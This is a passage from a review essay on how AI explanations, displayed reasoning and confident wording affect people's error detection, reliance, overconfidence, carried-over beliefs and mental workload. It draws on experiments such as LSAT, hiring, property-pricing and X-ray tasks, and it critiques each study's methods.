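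A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction because there is no text to point to. Missing steps were also the most common error when the researchers examined reasoning from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they acknowledge that some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to state.

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one 40.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Agreement and trust barely changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these averages seem to include reasoning that had no errors, because the average for the three kinds of error alone would be about 58%. Part of the drop may therefore come from people reporting fewer errors that weren't there.

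People who missed an error gave the system an average trust score of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without errors. Those who reported the error gave it 1.99. Someone who dislikes a verdict may search harder for a mistake, so these scores do not show that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless. Asking about errors also prompted people to look for them, so ordinary readers probably notice fewer. Nobody saw a verdict without reasoning, so the experiment has no baseline for trust.

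### Displayed reasoning and what the AI doesn't know

Many chatbots show some of the model's reasoning, often shortened, before the answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how this affects people who know something the AI doesn't.

In one experiment, 752 people decided which invented job applicants a company would have hired. Participants and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could study the same ten past decisions. In the first 20 rounds, both knew each applicant's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants received a third rating, for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a brief explanation, with one line of reasoning leading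 to it, or an extensive explanation, with three.

| Shown with the recommendation | Agreement, same information as the AI | Agreement, with the extra rating | Accuracy gain from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Extensive reasoning raised agreement with the AI by 2.0 points in the first half and 4.4 in the second. The task was designed so that the AI was more accurate than people who had the same information, so agreeing with it more often in the first half was sensible, and accuracy rose slightly. In the second half, people had the rating that counted most towards the hiring decision, which made them more accurate than the AI. The second rise matters more, both because it is larger and because people were giving up a better-informed judgement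 for a worse one.

The extra rating still helped everyone, but it helped less when people saw the reasoning. This is partly because the reasoning had already raised accuracy a little in the first half. Participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes how much the missing rating mattered. Chen and colleagues describe the higher agreement as higher trust, although agreement measures behaviour.

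The displayed text was an edited version of Gemini's reasoning in which every line of reasoning led to the recommendation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people the full, unedited reasoning of DeepSeek R1. Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They had finished high school and could follow the language of mathematics, physics and chemistry, but could seldom solve the problems themselves.

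| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. The table supports this for one-sided arguments, but people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Showing arguments on both sides was the only format that noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, by seven points, while raising acceptance of right ones. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even this reduction could be due to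 chance.

When people rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Palod and colleagues report that most of the answers with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, so confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning. People in the hiring experiment had no such warning, because Gemini's reasoning could not reveal an applicant's rating for personality fit.

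### When prose improves accuracy

The largest improvement comes from a small experiment with logic questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten difficult LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the model's answers were right and four were wrong, and paid the students for each question they answered correctly.

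| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected wrong answers more often than any other group, which required both rejecting the answer and picking the right option. They also followed more of the model's right answers, and they were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations on LSAT questions made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. The expert explanations in both experiments came from the same source, but ChatGPT-5's were more useful.

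The cost-benefit account may explain this. An explanation of a logic question uses the same language as the question, so a student can check each step against the passage. If ChatGPT-5's explanations made those steps easier to follow, they would have reduced the effort of checking, but Cohen and colleagues did not measure that effort.

The gain in accuracy was statistically reliable, but each group had only 20 people, who each saw only four wrong answers. Corrections rose from 22 to 38 out of 80 opportunities. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and corrections. This is very unlikely for two different measures, so one set may be a copying error, which makes the evidence that explanations helped people correct errors less certain.

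The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles. In another experiment, 100 students chose the missing panel in grids of shapes. Those who saw an AI's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, compared with 24.6% for those working alone, but no type of extra information made a reliable difference. Students who read explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. However, differences in correction rates narrowly missed significance (p = .055). Readers have to turn a description of shapes back into a picture before they can check it. This experiment also used a different model, so the type of puzzle may not fully explain why the results differed.

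Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, took another approach and trained a model to write explanations that lead people to the right answer. The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short post. Instead of giving a verdict, the explanations listed things to look for. The training had three stages:

1. Volunteers made 21,263 decisions with the help of cues written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. They were right 51.3% of the time.
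2. The researchers used these decisions to train a small program that predicts how people will respond to a given post and explanation.
3. They trained Qwen 3.6, a language model with downloadable weights, to write explanations that scored well with this program.

The main part of an explanation's score was log *q*, where *q* is the predicted probability that a reader will answer correctly. A fall in *q* from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers log *q* about six times as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, so the training strongly discourages explanations that would mislead nearly everyone.

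The researchers then tested the explanations with 1,277 people and new posts. Readers of the trained model's explanations were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for explanations from the same model before training and 50.2% for no explanation. Other methods reached at most 55.2%. One of them trained Qwen on which explanations people preferred, so the explanations people liked did not necessarily help them. In a second task, people identified American politicians' parties from their speeches with 61.7% accuracy when they had the trained model's explanations and 50.7% when they had none.

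The researchers' analysis suggests that ordinary explanations helped so little because they tended to point to signs of human authorship even when an AI had written the post. For example, one AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous too". An explanation could draw attention to the informal wording, which suggests a person, or to the neatly balanced emotions, which suggest an AI. After training, 81.4% of explanations for AI-written posts pointed towards an AI, compared with less than 40% for the other methods.

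But a list of cues that all point the same way is close to a verdict. Shu and colleagues had no group that saw only Qwen's verdict, so we can't tell whether readers learned to weigh the evidence or just followed the answer the cues implied. When Qwen stood in for human participants during the project, it was right 76.4% of the time, so its verdict alone might have helped people more than the cues did. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how often people followed misleading cues, which would be this task's equivalent of overreliance.

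### What people do in real conversations

Participants in experiments have to make a decision about each answer, but in everyday use people can ignore an explanation, ask for evidence or leave. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what users wrote next in 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains conversations from ChatGPT users who agreed to have them collected.

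In the 368,644 exchanges where a user replied to a verifiable claim or recommendation, a language model classified 28.7% of the replies as questioning it. Some asked for support ("Are you sure?"), which the researchers call checking, and others disputed the answer or offered a correction, which they call challenging. In the remaining replies, users carried on without visible doubt.

Visible reasoning was not consistently associated with the kind of question people asked. When an answer included a reasoning trace, users' questions leaned towards challenging the answer rather than checking it in ShareChat (a ratio of 0.88), but towards checking it in WildChat (1.16). The two collections contain different users and models and record reasoning in different ways, any of which could explain the reversal. These ratios only compare two ways of questioning an answer, so they don't show whether reasoning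 makes people question answers more often.

Users were slightly more likely to question answers with uncertain wording. Relative to accepting the answer, they were 10% more likely to check it and 4% more likely to challenge it. *Critical or Compliant?* found an effect in the same direction for hedged wording, with much stronger evidence that the wording was the cause. The conversation's topic, purpose and stage predicted users' reactions better than the answer's features did, but neither predicted them well.

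One advantage of transcripts is that these users were working on their own tasks and nobody had told them to look for errors. But transcripts record behaviour, not trust. A user who carries on may trust the answer, may have checked it elsewhere or may not care whether it is right. People who stopped replying are missing altogether. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct, so they could not measure overreliance. Accepting 71% of answers would be sensible if nearly all of them were right. One person reviewed a sample of the classifier's labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many checking or challenging replies the classifier missed.

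No one assigned the wording of the answers at random, either. If a model hedges mostly on hard questions, users may query those answers more often because the questions are hard, even if they never notice the hedging.

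## Do explanations make people overconfident?

Overconfidence means being surer than one's accuracy warrants. People who use an AI system can be overconfident about their own answers, about the AI's accuracy, or about their understanding of how the AI works. A loan officer might be too sure that an applicant will repay, too sure that the program is usually right, or too sure of knowing why it recommended the loan. An explanation could affect one of these and leave the others unchanged, so researchers measure them separately:

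- Confidence in one's own answer: people rate how sure they are after each decision, and researchers compare the ratings with how often they were right.
- Confidence in the AI: people estimate how likely the AI's answer is to be right, and researchers compare the estimates with its actual accuracy.
- Confidence in one's understanding: people rate how well they understand the model and then take a test, such as predicting its output for new cases.

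The comparison is simplest when people state their confidence as a percentage. Suppose someone answers 100 questions and is "90% sure" of 50 answers and "60% sure" of the other 50.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 10 points |
| Average: 75% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 15 points |

This person is overconfident by 15 points on average. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy at each level. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups the answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

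ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) · |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. In the example, the error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 points. The formula uses only the size of each gap, so underconfidence raises the error too.

Well-calibrated confidence doesn't always help catch mistakes. If someone says "60% sure" every time and is right 60% of the time, they have no calibration error, but you can't use their confidence to tell which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination. They take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. This share, called the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. In the example it is 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

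Many experiments measure confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. A rating of 5.8 out of 7 is not a probability, so these experiments can't measure how overconfident people are, only whether their confidence rises when their accuracy does not.

### Confidence in one's own answer

AI advice alone can make people very overconfident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some participants could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was not a sensible way to save effort.

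In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. Across the experiments' unpaid conditions, access to the AI reduced accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. People with the AI therefore attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have got right without it. The effect on declining was about as large when the advice appeared automatically.

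One of the experiments, with 812 people, also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| | Declined to answer | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no payment | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
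| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, payment | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Without the AI or payment, people's average confidence was close to their accuracy. With the AI, their confidence was about 66 points too high. Payment improved accuracy, partly because people consulted the AI less often, but hardly changed how often they declined.

Under these payment rules, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. People with the AI were 73.5% confident on average, so answering made sense by their own estimate. But they overestimated their chance of being right and, based on the figures in the table, lost about six cents per question, compared with about one cent for people without the AI.

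Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that is usually right, and the effect would probably be smaller with one. They also did not vary explanations, and the model was instructed to answer briefly. Overconfidence on this scale can therefore arise without explanations from the AI, so a study of explanations has to separate their effect from that of the advice.

Cohen and colleagues did this with 27 people who solved the same kind of visual puzzle as the students in the previous section. For each puzzle, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a heat map or a paragraph from a language model. They could change their answer and their confidence rating at each step.

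| | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The rise in confidence was statistically significant (p = .010) but small, at a fifth of a point. Because the explanation always came last, some of the rise may have come from looking at the same puzzle for a third time.

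Experiments that compare advice with and without an explanation have mostly found no change in confidence. In an experiment by Sun, average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict and 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty. When the AI was wrong, the averages were 5.70, 5.59 and 5.76. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found no significant difference in confidence among people who made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, or with AI advice and an explanation about fairness. Marusich and colleagues tested explanations ranging from neutral to extremely persuasive and found no evidence that they affected calibration.

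Even when explanations don't change people's confidence, they can be a problem if people check less. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations did not significantly change how confident people were or how much advice they accepted. But eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about, so they may have been just as confident in decisions they had examined less closely.

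Other studies measured confidence in ways that can't isolate the effect of explanations. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles before and after seeing an AI's prediction and an explanation. Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75, while agreement with the reference labels barely changed, from 47% to about 50%. Confidence rose with every type of explanation, whether or not the AI's prediction matched the reference label, so the prediction itself may have caused the rise.

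In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with help rated their confidence above 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. Those who read a language model's explanations were less confident than those who read passages retrieved by a search, whether they were right or wrong. Explanations may therefore inflate confidence less than other kinds of supporting text.

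### Confidence in the AI's accuracy

A language model gives some answers a much higher probability than others, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's uncertainty from that text. In the study, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had given each answer.

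In the first experiment, people read the models' default explanations. The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while people did little better than guessing.

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

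People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. They may have done so partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. The researchers picked questions for which the models had a wide range of confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that does better on ordinary questions would expect a higher score. The choice of questions does not explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own probabilities separated the two on the same questions.

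A second experiment tested the effect of length. Some participants read long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and others read short ones (24 to 34 words). The shortest texts, of about nine words, gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in the AI when they read a short explanation than when they read a text without reasons, and more confident still when they read a long one. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons).

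This experiment gives clearer evidence than the first that explanations inflate confidence, because it includes a condition without reasons. However, it used early models, and most participants knew too little about the multiple-choice subjects to check the reasoning. A newer model's explanations helped students correct its mistakes on the LSAT questions in the previous section, where they could check each step.

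The wording of the explanations also had a strong effect on people's estimates, which were lower when the text began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with the default explanations. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right only 33% of the time, so knowing that the model's answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one.

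Explanations made of feature scores may have less effect on how accurate people think an AI is. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) asked people how accurate they expected an AI's predictions to be. The average answer was 71.8% among people who saw LIME explanations and 70.6% among those who saw only the predictions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants had received information about the model's performance on test data, which may have left little for an explanation to change. In the experiment by Nourani and colleagues, the sensible boxes on photographs of cats and dogs did not raise expectations either.

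### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again, this time lower. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

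One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a device mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Feature scores could encourage the same mistake because they list the parts of a decision but can hide how the model combines them, as in the loan example with "and" and "or".

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to SHAP. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default estimated by a random forest that used seven features. Red shading marked entries that raised the estimate, and blue shading marked those that lowered it. Participants could also call up more requests or enter an invented applicant to see what the model would predict.

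The researchers ran the study with 40 people guided by a moderator and 107 online. At each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also knowing how they interact.

| Stage | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
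| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output in eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Both groups had learned something, but much less than a rating above 4 suggests. Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group lowered their ratings.

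Among participants who talked through their reasoning, one decided that credit history alone determined the prediction, then found a case that contradicted this. Others remembered fragments such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" but missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered.

Chromik and colleagues conclude that people fall for the illusion of explanatory depth when they rely on SHAP explanations. The results show that people overrated their understanding, but not that the explanations were the main cause. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, and the rating rose by only 0.42 afterwards. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so we can't tell how much of that increase was real learning. The online group's ratings fell only after people learned their scores, and hearing that they got most of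 a hard test wrong would lower almost anyone's rating. The moderated group's results are closer to the original finding, because ratings fell as soon as people had to put their understanding into words. That group also spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations.

Other experiments, including the one in which people predicted GPT-4's answers, also suggest that explanations raise perceived understanding more than actual understanding. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, students who read a language model's explanations of logic questions rated their understanding at 4.40 out of 5, only slightly higher than the 4.10 from students who read explanations of visual puzzles. But the logic group corrected wrong answers nearly three times as often.

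He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, suggest that the illusion may also cause overreliance. They had 306 people make loan decisions and gave some explanations through a dashboard and others through a chat. Both groups clearly relied on the AI too much, and a version of the chat that used a language model made this worse. Another possible cause is that people assumed a system that could answer their questions was competent, whether or not they felt they understood it.

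### Beliefs that people carry to other tasks

Someone who sees that a model values a balcony at €500 may draw a conclusion about the model, or may change their own view of what balconies are worth. The changed view stays with them after they stop using the AI. Bauer and colleagues studied such changes in two experiments.

In the first study, 607 people decided whether to lend money to borrowers described only by ten traits, such as patience and competitiveness. Lenders doubled their money if the borrower repaid and were left with nothing otherwise. Participants made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's predictions, and then decided on the first ten borrowers again without help. During the middle stage, some also saw bar charts of each trait's LIME score.

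At the start, people relied most on how agreeable a borrower was, which the model hardly used. Those who saw the charts gave agreeableness 45% less weight while the charts were on screen, but returned to their old weighting afterwards. They already distrusted competitive borrowers, and the charts supported this view. After the charts were removed, they gave competitiveness about two and a half times as much weight as before. People who saw only the predictions did not significantly change how they weighed any trait in the long run.

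The charts made decisions worse. At the start, people with and without charts both chose the more profitable option about 60% of the time. With the AI's help, people without charts did so 63.1% of the time and people with charts 57.5%. After the help ended, the figures were 62.7% and 56.5%. Much of the difference came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, people with charts refused the loan 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without. The AI's prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so the people with charts who refused were in effect counting it twice.

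The second experiment measured beliefs directly by asking 153 estate agents and other property professionals how much an apartment's city (Frankfurt or Cologne), a balcony, and the district's share of Green voters added to or took off its price per square metre. Each then priced eight apartments with no help, with an AI's price, or with both the AI's price and its SHAP values, and stated their beliefs again. Beliefs changed by an average of €299 among those who saw SHAP values and by about €165 in each of the other two groups.

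Bauer and colleagues describe the new belief as a mixture of the old one and the explanation:

new belief = *a* × old belief + (1 − *a*) × explanation

According to the study's estimates, people who saw explanations moved their own valuations roughly a quarter of the way towards those in the explanations. For example, someone who thought a balcony was worth €200 and saw a SHAP value of €600 would end up at about €300.

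Explanations had more influence when they confirmed what the person already believed. The researchers counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, for example if both had a balcony raising the price. The explanation's estimated weight was 0.47 when the signs matched and 0.30 when they differed. For beliefs that people held with high confidence, it was 0.45 when the signs matched and 0.15 when they differed. For less confident beliefs, the difference could be due to chance.

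Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because a rational learner should give evidence the same weight whether or not it fits their beliefs. That is true if the learner knows how reliable the source is. A professional who is sure that balconies raise prices might reasonably doubt a model that disagrees and give its explanation less weight. This reasoning would not justify how the lenders in the first experiment responded, since their confirmed beliefs led them to worse decisions.

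Finally, the professionals priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. They had no AI to help them with this task and had seen no explanations about the city.

| Share of Green voters in the district | Earlier help: none | Earlier help: AI's price | Earlier help: price and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
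| High | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

In the SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne, districts with many and few Green voters differed by about €1,265. People who had seen these values priced the Chemnitz districts €2,952 apart, so they applied the pattern to a new market and exaggerated it. Each person priced only one Chemnitz apartment, so each average is based on few people, and the effect for districts with many Green voters is only borderline significant. Overall, the estimates of people who had seen the SHAP values were no less accurate than other people's. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs from an explanation can spread to other tasks, but not that they did harm there.

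An explanation that conflicts with people's own reasoning can also make them less confident. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which experts made predictions and could hand any case over to an AI. Experts who first saw an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, handed over more cases and made better choices about which ones. This happened mainly when the explanation showed that the AI reasoned differently from the expert, which reduced overconfidence. An earlier version of the paper, *Knowing (Not) to Know*, notes that experts may also lose confidence in cases they would have got right.

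## Do explanations raise or lower mental workload?

An explanation can raise or lower the mental workload of a whole task, because it gives people more to take in but can also save them work. For example, a heat map that marks one corner of a circuit board adds a picture to look at, but it may spare an inspector from searching the rest of the board.

A little notation shows when each effect should win. Suppose a task takes effort *t* without an explanation, reading the explanation takes effort *r*, and a person who has read it can skip part of the original work, worth *s*. The total effort with an explanation is then

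*t* − *s* + *r*

An explanation lowers mental workload only if it saves more effort than it takes to read. It can't save more effort than the task requires, so an explanation that is harder to read than the task is to do will always add to the reader's workload. Explanations should help most when the task is hard and the explanation is short and easy to apply. They should add work when the task is easy, when the explanation needs a lot of interpretation, or when it arrives after the person has already done the task.

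Some of the extra effort may be worthwhile. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) describes effort devoted to integrating new information, which psychologists call "germane load". For example, a loan officer might work harder to understand an explanation but learn something useful from it, such as that the model ignores savings. A workload score would measure only the effort.

For years, researchers mostly assumed the effects of explanations on users' mental workload instead of measuring them. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, searched five databases and found 2,814 publications that might be relevant. Seventeen dealt with these effects, and only five of those had tested them.

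### Experiments in which workload fell

Herm then ran an experiment with 246 medical students, who judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19. A neural network had classified the same kind of X-ray with 96% accuracy. Each student judged one X-ray without an explanation and one with each of five types of explanation, and rated the mental effort of each judgement from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time |
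|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the model works overall | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| What change would alter the result | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar X-rays | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why the model did not give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Which area of the X-ray mattered most | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

All five types of explanation reduced the students' effort. Without an explanation, the students did no better than guessing, so the task was very hard for them and an explanation could save them a lot of effort. Marking an area of the X-ray showed them where to look. An explanation of the whole model gave them more to read, and they still had to apply it to the X-ray themselves.

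Herm also reports a strong negative correlation between effort and accuracy (−0.86). Its p value of 0.024 fits a correlation of that size across only seven data points, so the correlation seems to have been calculated from the seven points of the effort scale, not the 1,476 individual judgements. It doesn't show that lower effort made the students more accurate, because a more helpful explanation could have both reduced effort and raised accuracy. Herm does not split the results by whether the model was right, and acknowledges that fast answers could be a sign of overreliance.

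An explanation can be hard to understand and still make the task easier. In *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), the research group CG3HCI summarizes its own study, in which users found counterfactual explanations harder to understand. When the AI was right, however, these explanations reduced users' cognitive load and made them rely on the AI more. In the notation above, *s* exceeded *r* in those cases, even though *r* was high.

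Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings when nobody knows the formula linking settings to results. They asked 213 people to adjust an imaginary machine until it produced a soft-boiled egg. The AI recommended values for six settings, and some of these values were slightly wrong. Participants had five attempts at each egg. They cooked three eggs with the recommendations alone, then three different eggs with explanations as well, which came as a bar chart, a list of rules or a sentence. The explanations showed which settings to leave alone and gave a range for each of the others. One explanation narrowed the range for the egg's starting temperature from 0–35°C to 32–34°C.

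Participants cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without explanations and 54% with them. They also filled in the NASA Task Load Index after each set of three eggs. With explanations in the form of rules, mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100, but the overall index barely changed, from 43.0 to 42.6. Averaged across all three explanation formats, mental demand also fell while the overall index barely changed.

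| Scale | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Physical demand | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| Time pressure | 31.0 | 29.5 |
| Effort | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Frustration | 49.3 | 41.6 |
| Own performance (higher is better) | 37.4 | 54.4 |
| Overall index, as published | 44.8 | 44.1 |
| Overall index, with performance reversed | 49.0 | 42.6 |

The published index understates the fall in workload. The index should count poor performance as workload, so a performance scale on which higher means better has to be reversed before averaging. The published figures match a plain average of the six ratings without this reversal, so participants' greater satisfaction with their results counted as extra workload and cancelled out most of the improvement. With the scale reversed, the overall index falls by about six points, and by nearly seven for the group with rules.

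Practice could explain some or all of that fall, because everyone cooked the eggs without explanations first. Chakraborty and colleagues gave each egg different settings so that people couldn't reuse an earlier solution. But by the fourth egg, participants had still had practice with the sliders, the feedback and the effects of the settings, which could have made the task feel less demanding. The study had no group that cooked all six eggs without explanations, so we can't tell how much practice alone reduces workload. The three formats did not differ significantly on any scale, which is consistent with practice causing the fall, but also with the formats being equally good.

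### Experiments in which workload rose

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, found the opposite. Their 180 participants studied six charts of a probe's planned descent to Mars, decided whether to land it, saw an AI's verdict and decided again. The AI was right 60% of the time. Some participants also read a one-sentence explanation of the verdict, such as that the heating looked risky. Others saw information about conditions on Mars before the charts, and another group received both.

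Each kind of help raised mental demand compared with no help, but also raised the share of correct final decisions from about 70% to about 80%. The explanation may have added work because participants saw it after they had read the charts and reached a decision. By then it could save them very little, and anyone who wanted to check it had to go back to the charts. The explanations for the egg machine, by contrast, came before people did the work. However, Srivastava and Feigh took the data for the no-help group from an earlier experiment, so differences between the two sets of participants may have contributed to these results.

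*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) also found that more explanation meant more work. In this study, 70 healthcare workers had 15 minutes to improve a model that predicts diabetes by correcting its training data, for example by removing implausible values. One group saw explanations of the data, another saw explanations of the model (its main rules and most important features), and a third saw both. The third group reported a significantly higher workload than either of the others, but 89% of its members made the model more accurate, compared with 40% and 59% in the other two groups. Trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. The combined explanations were therefore worth the extra effort for this task. Because every group saw explanations, the study can't show whether explanations raise workload compared with having none.

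*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images. They began alone, then received an AI's diagnosis, its probabilities, the suspected location of the tumour and finally areas of high and low confidence. Stress rose with some of these additions, but fatigue may have contributed, because all the clinicians received them in the same order, with ten images at each stage.

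### Simpler explanations leave things out

Developers can make an explanation easier to read by showing less. According to *Incremental XAI* (2024), the most common method is to limit the number of features, which also limits what the explanation can express. In *COGAM* (2020), Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues tried to measure this trade-off using models that predict house prices.

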